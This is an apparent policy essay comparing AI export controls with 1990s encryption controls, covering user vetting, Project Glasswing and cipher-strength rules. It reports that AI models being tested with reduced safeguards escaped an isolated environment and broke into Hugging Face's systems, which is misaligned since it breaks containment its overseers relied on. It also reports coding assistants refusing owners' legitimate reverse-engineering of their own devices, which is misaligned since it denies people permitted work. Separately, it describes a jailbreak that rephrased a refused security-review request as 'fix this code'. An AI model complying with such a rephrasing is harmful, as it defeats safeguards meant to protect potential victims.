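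Woodward and Rogoyski use the case to show that attackers can get at closed models through ordinary commercial accounts. They are right, but in the same case a state-backed group chose a hosted American model, and the host caught it. If the group had downloaded a model and run it on its own machines, no provider would have been watching. Restricting a capability may also reduce the number of attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski mention early evidence of unskilled teams using AI to scale up conventional attacks, and these teams are presumably the most likely to give up when a tool is hard to get.

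Security professionals' main complaint in June was that law-abiding users bear the loss. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led an open letter that more than 40 people had signed within two days of the order, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, in a passage quoted by SC Media.

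Katie Moussouris, one of the signatories, had read the Amazon researchers' paper. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Defenders do this every day, and she argues that no provider could block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

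Moussouris also says that the controls do nothing to impede attackers. This goes further than her evidence, since any attacker with a Fable 5 account lost access too. If attackers could easily switch to GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model, they lost little, but defenders could have switched too. A stronger argument that the controls hurt defenders more is that honest companies had built the model into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. The imbalance would probably have been worse under a lasting rule based on nationality, because companies would obey it while criminals would lie about their nationality.

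### Satellite navigation and the building of rivals

Woodward and Rogoyski's second historical comparison is with GPS. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In their account, this possibility alone led others to build their own systems. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its neglected GLONASS satellites and the Europeans built Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances about AI would be even less credible, because the models belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to the government.

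GPS resembles a hosted model more closely than encryption does. Its users receive a signal but never possess the satellites, so the US government can withhold it. The comparison therefore holds even if a model's weights are not public and the model is not easy to copy. A government can have complete technical control over a service and still lose most of the benefit, because the countries that depend on the service stop relying on it.

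The satellite navigation example proves less than it seems to, though. Russia and China had military reasons to want their own systems whatever Washington promised, so only Galileo clearly supports the point about allies. Europe could also afford to build Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves find that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier models. A single cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs three to five billion dollars, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, Britain's national AI supercomputer. If the United States denied them access, most countries could only adopt someone else's model, usually a Chinese one.

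Graylin and Rosenwasser think this has already happened with chips. The United States tightened its controls for three years while the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed, and they suggest that the controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing it to build a cheaper system of its own. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited American chips. One of their own examples also complicates the argument. When Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. Beijing may have been protecting a domestic industry that the controls had created, or it may have wanted that industry all along.

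Jamison favours the first kind of explanation for export controls in general. He accepts that controls can work for a while, but says they encourage alternative suppliers, which tend to stay. He would still deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals, but objects to restrictions on everyone else. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), also objects to misapplied controls rather than to all controls. He doubts that the June order denied much to anyone, because at least four other countries have hacking capabilities equal or close to those of the United States.

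Woodward and Rogoyski make a larger concession, writing that even if restriction ultimately fails, "it fails slowly", and a country locked out for months or years suffers real harm. They intend this as a warning to countries that depend on American models, but a government restricting a capability would be hoping to gain those same months or years.

### The open-weight paradox

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open weights are one of the few ways countries that cannot train advanced models can run AI under their own control. If richer countries restrict those weights and offer nothing in their place, he expects people to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Activity would then move from places where auditors can see some of it to places where they can see very little, so a restriction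 meant to improve safety would leave governments knowing less about what people are doing.

His evidence shows that some people get around restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. But the survey counts a company with three disobedient employees the same as one where everybody ignores the ban, so it is weak evidence of how much use the bans prevented.

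Gomes also argues that restricting weights does not fix a deeper weakness, which is that further training can remove a model's safety training. Researchers did this with as few as ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The method worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted but allowed customers to adapt. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, however, a host can inspect the examples that customers submit or stop offering the service.

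His remedy is to govern the hardware. Chips would carry a tamper-proof security module that could prove facts about a computation, such as how much computing power a training run had used, without revealing the model. He proposes three rules to begin with:

- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on registered installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
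- Chips would report regularly to a licensing authority and lose some of their abilities if they failed to.

An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the records and investigate anomalies. Several parties would have to approve any decision to disable chips, to guard against abuse. Companies that distribute open-weight models commercially would also be liable for foreseeable harm.

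The second rule would end free copying of the most capable models, a considerable restriction for a paper that defends openness. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use would stay outside the scheme for years, and that most secure hardware available today relies on ordinary processors, which run models about twelve times more slowly than AI chips. The three rules also would not single out one capability. They deal with amounts of computing and numbers of copies, so a chip enforcing them would apply the same limits to a model writing an attack program as to one translating a letter. Gomes cites small models on home computers as a reason why restriction fails, but these would largely escape his scheme as well.

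### Governing deployment and harmful use

The other writers would mostly regulate what people do with models. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to publish their criteria for restricting a model, legislate on particular uses, and let defenders in allied countries keep their access when others lose it. They also attribute much of the near-term risk to careless deployment. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Better isolation might have prevented this, but an export licence would not have.

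Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to foreigners and regulate them at home. They point out that China requires a security assessment before any public release, yet its industry has not stalled, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Lewis would require the use of AI tools to find and repair software flaws, so that attackers have fewer to exploit.

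Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It predicts that people will get around any single point of control, and suggests several layers, including limits on training compute and control over access to running models. This approach assumes that governments can at least partly withhold some capabilities, provided they do not rely on one barrier.

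The Export Administration Regulations already restrict exports of code-breaking and penetration tools when the exporter has reason to think someone will misuse them. A company that hosts a model can sometimes tell from a customer's requests that such misuse is likely. But a company usually does not know who has downloaded weights it has published, so such a rule would rarely restrict it, and the government would have to pursue the attacker instead.

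## The view that delay is achievable and worth having

Someone who favours a temporary restriction can accept that software leaks and that rivals eventually catch up. They claim only that most people will get the capability later than they otherwise would, and that a government can do something useful in the meantime. Officials thought about the encryption controls in much the same way. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which advised relaxing the controls, drew on discussions with senior officials to identify two purposes of the controls: to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, and to let the government learn about commercial products, and influence them, when companies asked permission to export. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would be able to intercept less in the long run.

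### How export rules weakened encryption at home

Diffie and Landau offer the most persuasive support for this view, because they wanted the controls removed but still thought they had worked, both at home and abroad. They wrote that the policy had succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

Diffie and Landau explain this by what customers want. People buy a computer system for some purpose other than security, which is a supporting feature that works well only if the designers build it in from the start. Few buyers would reject a good program because its key was short, so a company could ship the exportable version to everybody. Companies would have paid to produce two versions if Americans had demanded good security strongly enough, they add, but Americans never did.

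Programming a second key length was cheap. According to the National Research Council, most of the extra cost came from marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining two products. With two key lengths, a program that ran on fifty kinds of computer would have needed a hundred versions.

The Council's examples show how this worked even when Americans could legally get something better. In the United States, Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with keys of up to 128 bits. It also offered a free download, which had only export-grade encryption because foreigners could reach it. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not.

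Some developers removed more than the rules required. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of computer users, could also encrypt their messages. Products that only checked identity were exempt from the strict controls, but most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the encryption code, including the part that the identity checks needed.

Finding security flaws fits this pattern fairly well. Most customers of a general-purpose model do not buy it for that purpose, so a provider can weaken the ability for everyone without losing many of them. Anthropic did roughly this with Fable 5, whose safeguards applied to Americans too. Code generation fits badly because it is a main reason customers buy these models. They would quickly notice its absence and look for another supplier.

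A second version of a product also costs less to offer than it did under the encryption controls. A company that hosts a model can put different safeguards on the same weights for different customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An AI restriction therefore depends less on companies giving everybody the weaker product.

### How much delay the controls achieved

The Council concluded that supporters of the controls were right that they had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls had clearly limited their sales of encryption abroad. Foreign companies had not filled the gap. In January 1996 a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer.

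Critics preferred a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by the end of March 1996. The two findings are compatible. Most encryption available on the internet came as separate programs that people had to find, install and remember to use, and the Council thought these threatened interception less than encryption built into popular software. It also found poor designs among the foreign products in the survey, including a British one that accepted a one-character key. But it did not think comparable American products were better on average, so the poor designs are evidence that good encryption was hard to get anywhere.

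NSA officials made the same distinction between availability and use. In *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell* (1997), the agency's deputy director told a House subcommittee that tens of millions of commercial products contained encryption but few people used it. He also said that serious users did not trust free security software from the internet. His evidence was thin, consisting of the agency's "impressions from market surveys, etc."

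Crowell said that encryption would not spread widely until there was a trusted system for issuing and checking keys, and he estimated that the cipher itself was perhaps 5% of what users needed. If he was right, encryption would have spread slowly in the 1990s even without export controls, which weakens the case for them. The Council also had difficulty separating the effect of the controls from that of weak demand. Encryption was rare even in the United States, where anyone could use it, and the Council attributed this to some combination of the controls and a general lack of interest in security. The American market doesn't show how encryption would have spread without the controls, because they had weakened the products sold there too.

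The claim that the controls succeeded for forty years should be discounted in a similar way. Diffie and Landau themselves explain that almost nobody outside governments wanted encryption for roughly the first twenty-five years, so the controls had little to restrict. They faced a real test only after the public research of the mid-1970s, and a severe one only when the internet created commercial demand.

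Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reaches a verdict close to the Council's. He finds that the controls "very likely limited" the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, possibly the ones who worried the government most, could still get it. He cites the Council's report for this, so his verdict is not independent evidence. He also attributes the policy's early success to an agreement reached around 1979, when the NSA persuaded many academics that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing their work. The policy deteriorated as that agreement broke down. Vermeer advises caution about using the encryption controls as a model for AI.

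The controls seem to have delayed ordinary use of strong encryption, although nobody has measured by how long. The Netscape case is the best evidence, because the company offered both a strong and a weak version and the export rules determined which one most Americans got. The controls hardly affected major powers. The Council notes that these countries generally used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict.

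### What a government gets for the delay

The value of a delay depends on what is delayed. In July 1999, two months before the government gave way on the controls, NSA deputy director McNamara argued against the SAFE bill in Congress. In her *Statement for the Record* (McNamara, 1999), she said that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted and that lifting the controls at once would speed up adversaries' use of encryption. She also said that "intelligence is perishable" and worthless if it arrives too late to affect a decision.

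This was a good argument for each further month of delay, but it also shows why the benefit could not outlast the controls. Some results of interception do last. McNamara's example was the Battle of Midway in 1942, which the United States won with the help of a broken Japanese code. But once a target encrypts its messages properly, the agency stops learning from them, however long it had been reading them.

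The Council saw a lasting benefit in delay. It wanted to keep some controls partly to "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust to being able to read less. Kuner (2014) argues in *We actually lost the crypto wars* that governments did adjust and in effect won the dispute without the public noticing. He mentions photographs that purport to show the NSA opening shipments of American-made computer equipment to plant bugs. Even if genuine, the photographs do not show that the agency needed the extra years to develop such methods.

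Delaying a flaw-finding capability could leave a more lasting gain, because flaws that defenders repair stay repaired after attackers get the tool. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and when it becomes widely accessible (Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). Society can use this time to prepare for misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly calls adaptation a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do.

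Neither source endorses export controls. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner presents using these buffers as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading. A buffer exists even without a government restriction, since the first models with a new ability are usually expensive and few companies have them. Anyone who wants a restriction has to show that it would lengthen the buffer enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

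Delaying code generation reduces output every month and has no benefit by itself. If a model would have saved a company ten days of programming a month, the company loses sixty days during a six-month ban and does not get them back when the ban ends. The government might use the six months to write liability rules, or companies might train people to review generated code. If they do neither, they will be no better prepared when the ban ends than when it began.

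### An illustration with patching

A simple model shows how much a delay might achieve for flaw-finding. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that many systems contain flaws that a new AI model can find, and that their owners patch half of the remaining exposed systems every h months. After h months half are still exposed, after 2h months a quarter, and after d months a share of 2^(−d/h). If a restriction keeps the model from attackers for d months, the share that owners have patched before the attackers arrive is

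1 − 2^(−d/h).

| Delay (d) | Half of the remainder patched every 2 months (h = 2) | Half of the remainder patched every 6 months (h = 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 50% | 21% |
| 6 months | 87.5% | 50% |
| 12 months | 98% | 75% |

With a six-month delay, fast patching protects seven systems in eight and slow patching only half. The share protected depends only on the ratio of the delay (d) to the time it takes to patch half the systems (h), so a government that cannot lengthen the delay can get the same result by helping owners patch faster. Slow patchers would need a delay of eighteen months to protect seven systems in eight. Each extra month protects fewer systems than the one before but burdens everyone who has lost the model about as much, which favours a short restriction over a long one.

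Some of the model's assumptions favor restriction. It assumes that owners eventually patch everything. If they never patch a fifth of the systems, the six-month figures fall to 70% and 40%. It also leaves out new software, which brings new flaws, and it counts every system equally, although an attacker may need only one unpatched system.

### Who decides when the delay ends

In the model, the government chooses the delay, d. In practice the delay ends when attackers can get an equivalent capability elsewhere, and the restricting government may have little influence over that date. The United States made its final concession on encryption in July 2000, weeks after a European decision. If officials plan for a six-month delay and a foreign company releases a comparable model after two months, slow patchers will have protected 21% of their systems instead of 50%. The benefit of a restriction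 therefore depends heavily on how quickly foreign and open-weight models catch up. For the flaws in the Amazon researchers' report, the delay may have been close to zero, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already identify them in Anthropic's tests.

A strict restriction may also end the delay sooner. The National Research Council warned in 1996 that tight controls made foreign companies more likely to enter the market, and that the US government might have only a short time to influence the encryption the world used. It cited how quickly Microsoft had overtaken IBM in the 1980s. It also complained that the government had made no significant change to the export rules in four years, long enough for several generations of software. A government that moves this slowly could easily keep a restriction after it has stopped delaying anyone.

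The end of the delay may also be hard to detect. A company that releases a model wants customers to know about it, but a foreign intelligence service that develops the same ability has good reason to keep it secret. Officials could then believe the delay was still in effect when the most capable attackers were already using an equivalent tool.

### When defenders lose the tool too

Delay helps only if people use the time to patch flaws. A model that finds flaws is also one of the best tools for patching them, so restricting it can slow that work. The encryption controls had a similar defect. Vermeer notes that they slowed the use of encryption inside the United States and so weakened the country's cybersecurity, in some ways for many years afterwards.

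The illustration gives a rough idea of how much protection could be lost if defenders are also denied the model. Suppose that owners with the model patch half of their remaining exposed systems every two months, and that owners without it take six months to do the same. A six-month restriction on attackers alone gives owners time to patch 87.5% of the systems. If defenders lose the model too, they patch only 50%, the same as under a two-month restriction that lets them keep it. If defenders cannot find the flaws at all without the model, they patch nothing before both sides get it on the same day, so the restriction only delays the race to patch or exploit the flaws.

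The argument for delay is therefore strongest when a restriction gives defenders a head start. Anthropic was trying to give them one with Project Glasswing until the June order interrupted it.

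## The view that hosted AI can be restricted by vetting users

To give defenders a head start, someone has to decide who the defenders are and keep the tool from everyone else. People who believe this is feasible think encryption is the wrong comparison. Anyone with a copy of a cipher could keep using it, but the provider of a hosted model can log requests, refuse them, limit how many a customer makes, or close the customer's account.

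### Physical and nonphysical assets

Vermeer offers some theoretical support for this view. His RAND report compares how governments dealt with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that they control physical assets far more easily than nonphysical ones such as knowledge and software. The United States tried to keep its nuclear secrets, but it could not recover a secret once it leaked, and foreign scientists could reach the same results on their own. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrated on uranium and plutonium, weapons tests and missiles. Encryption is the only one of the four technologies for which Vermeer finds no physical assets that a government could control.

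The physical assets behind a hosted frontier model are its chips and the buildings that house them. Vermeer thinks that elements of nuclear governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and run, and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor.

Vermeer does not go as far as the supporters of vetting. He counts model weights as nonphysical, like software, and warns policymakers against relying on control of their distribution. A hosted model runs on chips that are hard to move, but its weights are easy to copy, so vetting works only while the weights stay secret. If someone steals them, the provider cannot take back the copy by closing the thief's account. Vermeer also doubts that hardware controls would work if people could one day build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

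### Browsers that unlocked strong encryption for banks

The American government also tried restricting encryption by user. In May 1997 it agreed to allow encryption of any strength for certain financial transactions. RFE/RL's *East/West* (1998) reports that officials thought this fairly safe because banks had a "fairly strong track record" of working with law enforcement.

Strong encryption on a bank's server was of little use if the customer's browser had only the export-grade kind. Netscape and Microsoft solved this by shipping browsers that contained 128-bit encryption but used it only with approved websites. Microsoft called its version Server-Gated Cryptography, and the name came to cover both. It relied on certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity and that companies called certificate authorities issue. An approved bank bought a special certificate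 for its server. Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal, in *SSL step-up*, a Netscape patent, describe what happened when a customer connected:

1. The browser sent the website a list of ciphers it was willing to use, all of them export-grade.
2. The website replied with its certificate, and the two set up a weakly encrypted connection.
3. The browser looked for a special approval code in the certificate and checked that the approval came from an authority on a list built into the browser.
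4. If the certificate passed, the browser negotiated again before sending any data, and this time it offered strong ciphers. If the certificate failed, the browser kept the weak connection.

The browser had to negotiate twice because the standard for secure connections required it to list its ciphers before it had seen the certificate. Changing the standard was impractical because so many websites already used it. Users could not edit the list of authorities because it was supposed to contain only government-approved authorities.

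This arrangement needed very little vetting. Baily's *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography* says the certificate authorities signed contracts promising to issue the special certificates only to authorised users such as financial institutions. A bank's certificate covered all its customers, so nobody had to check them individually. When Microsoft (1997) launched its version that September, it said more than 20 international banks would use it, including Wells Fargo and the Mexican bank Inverlat.

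In September 1998 BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, went further and stopped requiring a licence for many sales to banks. After a one-time review, companies could send products of any key length to financial institutions in listed countries. Banks could use the products for their own business and with their customers, but customers could not use them to communicate with one another. A committee from five departments had picked 45 countries, mainly by whether they took part in laws and treaties against money laundering. It left out Mexico, although a Mexican bank had been among the first to adopt Microsoft's system.

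Exporters could still apply for a licence to sell to banks elsewhere. RFE/RL reports that the Commerce Department received more than 1,000 licence applications in the first eight months of the rules then in force and rejected none. The vetting may have kept almost nobody out, or companies may not have applied when they expected a refusal.

The government soon had to draw finer distinctions. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) extended the policy to insurers, online merchants and health organisations, but did not count makers of drugs or biochemicals as health organisations.

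### How users got round the switch

Server-Gated Cryptography was weak because the check ran on the user's own computer. In October 1997, about a month after Microsoft's launch, *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997) offered a free program that altered Netscape's browser to use 128-bit encryption with any website that supported it. Netscape had already shipped the cipher, so the program did not have to add one. McKay announced a later version, *Fortify for Netscape on OS/2* (1998), from Sydney, where American officials had little power to stop him.

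A change in government policy, rather than Fortify, ended the system. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export strong encryption to ordinary customers, which removed the reason for the system. Microsoft and other companies soon stopped shipping weak browsers, and the special certificates then made a difference only to people with old ones. The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* points out that those old browsers probably had other security flaws, and that the special certificates cost much more than ordinary ones.

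The best reason to expect vetting to work better for hosted AI than it did for encryption is that the check runs on the provider's computers, where users cannot alter it and the provider can update it. Users can still look for a jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers found one for Fable 5. But when Anthropic added a classifier to block their technique, it applied to every user at once. Netscape could have changed its next version, but it could not have repaired the browsers that people had already modified.

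### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others built or maintained important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

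After about a month, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for other companies' websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 6,202 reports of serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

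By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic was still early in the 90 days it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw, so more repairs were coming. But several maintainers told the company that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Approving more people to search for flaws would add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws unless some of them also helped with repairs.

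These totals do not show how much of the gain came from the new model, because partners might have found many of the same flaws with an older one. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder. Anthropic wrote that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting what they found. If so, vetting withheld something useful from attackers but gave defenders less of an advantage than the totals suggest.

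### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic never thought it would be enough to give 50 organisations access. On 2 June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, and each had to meet Anthropic's security standards before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In August the company made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, its product for scanning and repairing code (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

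In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens safeguards for security professionals. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the change, describes three tiers called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Higher tiers come with fewer blocks and stricter checks on identity and security. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which covers simulated attacks.

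All participants must let Anthropic retain data about their use. Those with Defense Access also have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the codes that let a program use an account. Anyone who copies a key can use it, so a provider that relies on keys may serve people it hasn't vetted.

In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu writes that OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu enrolled in it and has also applied to Anthropic's.

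### Who gets left out

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies, and diverts money and attention from repairing weak systems. It concedes, though, that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Most of the launch partners are among the world's largest technology companies, which supports the complaint about concentration. Anthropic could reply that a repair to Apple's or Microsoft's software protects everyone who uses it. That is a good reason to start with large companies, but not to limit access to them.

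Access has become easier for small defenders since April. Individuals can now apply, and TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the November version at the same price as its public counterpart, Fable 5.2. People with an occasional need are harder to accommodate. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began blocking owners who wanted to reverse-engineer their own devices (work out how a finished product functions). Someone with one broken gadget probably won't fill in the forms that a security company will complete to get a tool it uses every day.

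Before the June order, partners in more than 15 countries had access, and so, reportedly, did NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The exemption letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. Vetting made it easy to exclude the foreign organisations but did not require it, since Anthropic had already vetted the foreign partners.

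Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that everyone outside the United States must either build on American models that they might lose at any time or use domestic and open models, largely Chinese, that are a step behind. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls the government's new power a "kill switch" and doubts that other countries will now agree to give up Chinese models. Foreign users of GPS also worried about being cut off. This concern is hard to answer fully, because the power to cut off a customer is what makes vetting more effective than an encryption licence.

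### Pressure on the companies

A government that approves a company's customers also gains influence over the company. MacCarthy describes the American arrangement as de facto licensing, in which officials use export controls to decide which models the public gets. The Stimson Center worries that officials could use the same tools to punish companies that displease them. The administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic makes this a practical concern.

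Netscape faced a milder version of this problem. After Fortify spread, a Netscape programmer told McCullagh (1998), in *Fortification*, that the worst result would be the government revoking the company's export licence. Netscape would have been penalised for software it had not written and could not recall.

Clear rules would reduce this pressure. The 1998 bank exception stated publicly which institutions, countries and uses qualified, so a company could rely on it without asking an official each time. By contrast, Lutnick's June letter let him change the list of approved organisations at any time. Froman argues that without a proper law the government will keep improvising with export controls. A statute could state the grounds for refusing a customer and provide an appeal, although officials would presumably still want an emergency power.

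### When an equivalent model becomes public

Vetting no longer protects against attackers once they can download an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are 6 to 9 months behind the leading ones. Once attackers can download such a model, approved defenders would still have their tool, but the application process would mainly burden other defenders.

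MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. This could keep vetting useful for longer, but the United States would have no control over how long China kept the policy.

### Vetting every programmer

Vetting works tolerably well for advanced hacking ability because most customers do not need that ability. TrustList notes that an organisation doing general software work cannot get access to Mythos 5.2 and should use Fable or Opus instead. Those models still write code, so ordinary programmers have little reason to apply for Mythos. If a government restricted code generation, the publicly available models would be useless for programming, and almost everyone who programs would want approval.

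As a hypothetical example, if checking each applicant took one hour, one reviewer could check 200 organisations in five working weeks. Checking ten million programmers would take 5,000 reviewers a year. The provider would also have to repeat some checks as people changed jobs or lent out their accounts.

It is also unclear what the reviewers would check. Banks have regulators, and a security team can usually point to an employer and to systems it has permission to test. Programmers generally need no licence, and many people who write code are students, scientists or hobbyists with no employer to vouch for their programming. An honest applicant and a criminal could both truthfully say they wanted to write software.

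A government could try to copy the bank certificates by approving a few companies and letting each serve its own customers. This would reduce the number of applications, but the bank rule also let customers use the encryption only to deal with the bank, not with one another. Code generation has no comparably narrow use. A customer of an approved coding service could ask for a payroll program one day and part of an attack tool the next, so the provider would have to judge each request, as it already does for customers it has not vetted.

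## Whether the law can define one capability

All three views assume that a rule can describe what it restricts. The exporter, the licensing officer and eventually a judge must be able to agree on whether the description covers a product. A description can fail by covering harmless things that resemble the target, or by missing products that do the same job in another way. For encryption, officials tried describing the software by its strength and by its purpose, and had problems with both.

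### A limit measured in bits

Key length was a legal test that a company and an official could apply with the same result, but no number of bits separated civilian ciphers from military ones. Diffie and Landau compare it to classifying guns by calibre, which works because small arms have civilian uses and artillery has none. But a cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough for a top-secret message.

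A fixed number of bits also gives less protection every year. In July 1995 Hal Finney posted a recording of a web session encrypted with a 40-bit key and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The person who forwarded his announcement to the Bugtraq mailing list pointed out that the bank Wells Fargo had just started letting customers manage their accounts through Netscape. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* records other public searches that soon followed.

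| Challenge | Key | Who found it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, mainly with a cluster of Berkeley computers | 3.5 hours |
| January 1997 | 56-bit (DES) | Volunteers with up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days |
| January 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | distributed.net, a volunteer network | 39 days |
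| July 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | Electronic Frontier Foundation | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit (DES) | The Foundation and distributed.net together | 22 hours |

Most of these searches used spare time on ordinary computers. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated what an attacker could do with dedicated hardware. A programmable chip on a $400 card would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, for about eight cents per key. Finding a DES key would take a year and a half with $10,000 worth of these chips, 19 days with $300,000 worth, and three hours with $300,000 worth of custom chips. The paper recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years.

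The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built its machine to rebut official claims that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to read one DES message. The machine cost less than $250,000, took under a year to build and tested 88 billion keys a second. By luck, it found the key after trying only a quarter of the possibilities. An average search at that speed would take a little under five days, much longer than the three hours that Blaze and colleagues had predicted for a slightly larger budget. Even so, a medium-sized company could afford to break DES.

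If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the 40-bit limit of 1992 would have had to rise to 44 bits by 1998 to give customers the same protection. Officials had no schedule for raising it. They kept the limit at 40 bits for about four years and then moved to 56 as part of a bargain over key recovery. The outdated limit did not hurt the NSA, since messages it could already read became easier to read. But each public search for a key gave companies new evidence that the government was making them sell a defective product.

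### A limit based on function

The rules also distinguished software by what it did. The Munitions List covered software that kept messages secret, but not software that only authenticated them by proving who had sent them and that nobody had altered them. The State Department also left out one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string of bits from which nobody can practically recover the input. Computers use them to check passwords without storing the passwords.

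Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, thought the export-control exception for hash functions was silly. *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein* describes Snuffle, a tiny program he wrote that converts any one-way hash function into a cipher. The user supplies the hash function, and the cipher is as strong as that function. Xerox was already freely exporting the one Bernstein used.

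This example simplifies the idea and is not Snuffle's exact design. Alice and Bob share a secret key. Each feeds the key and the number 1 into the hash function and gets an output that begins 0110. Alice wants to send 1010. She compares the two strings bit by bit, writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, and sends 1100. Bob compares 1100 with 0110 in the same way and gets 1010. An eavesdropper sees 1100 but cannot calculate 0110 without the key. For the next four bits, Alice and Bob hash the key with the number 2.

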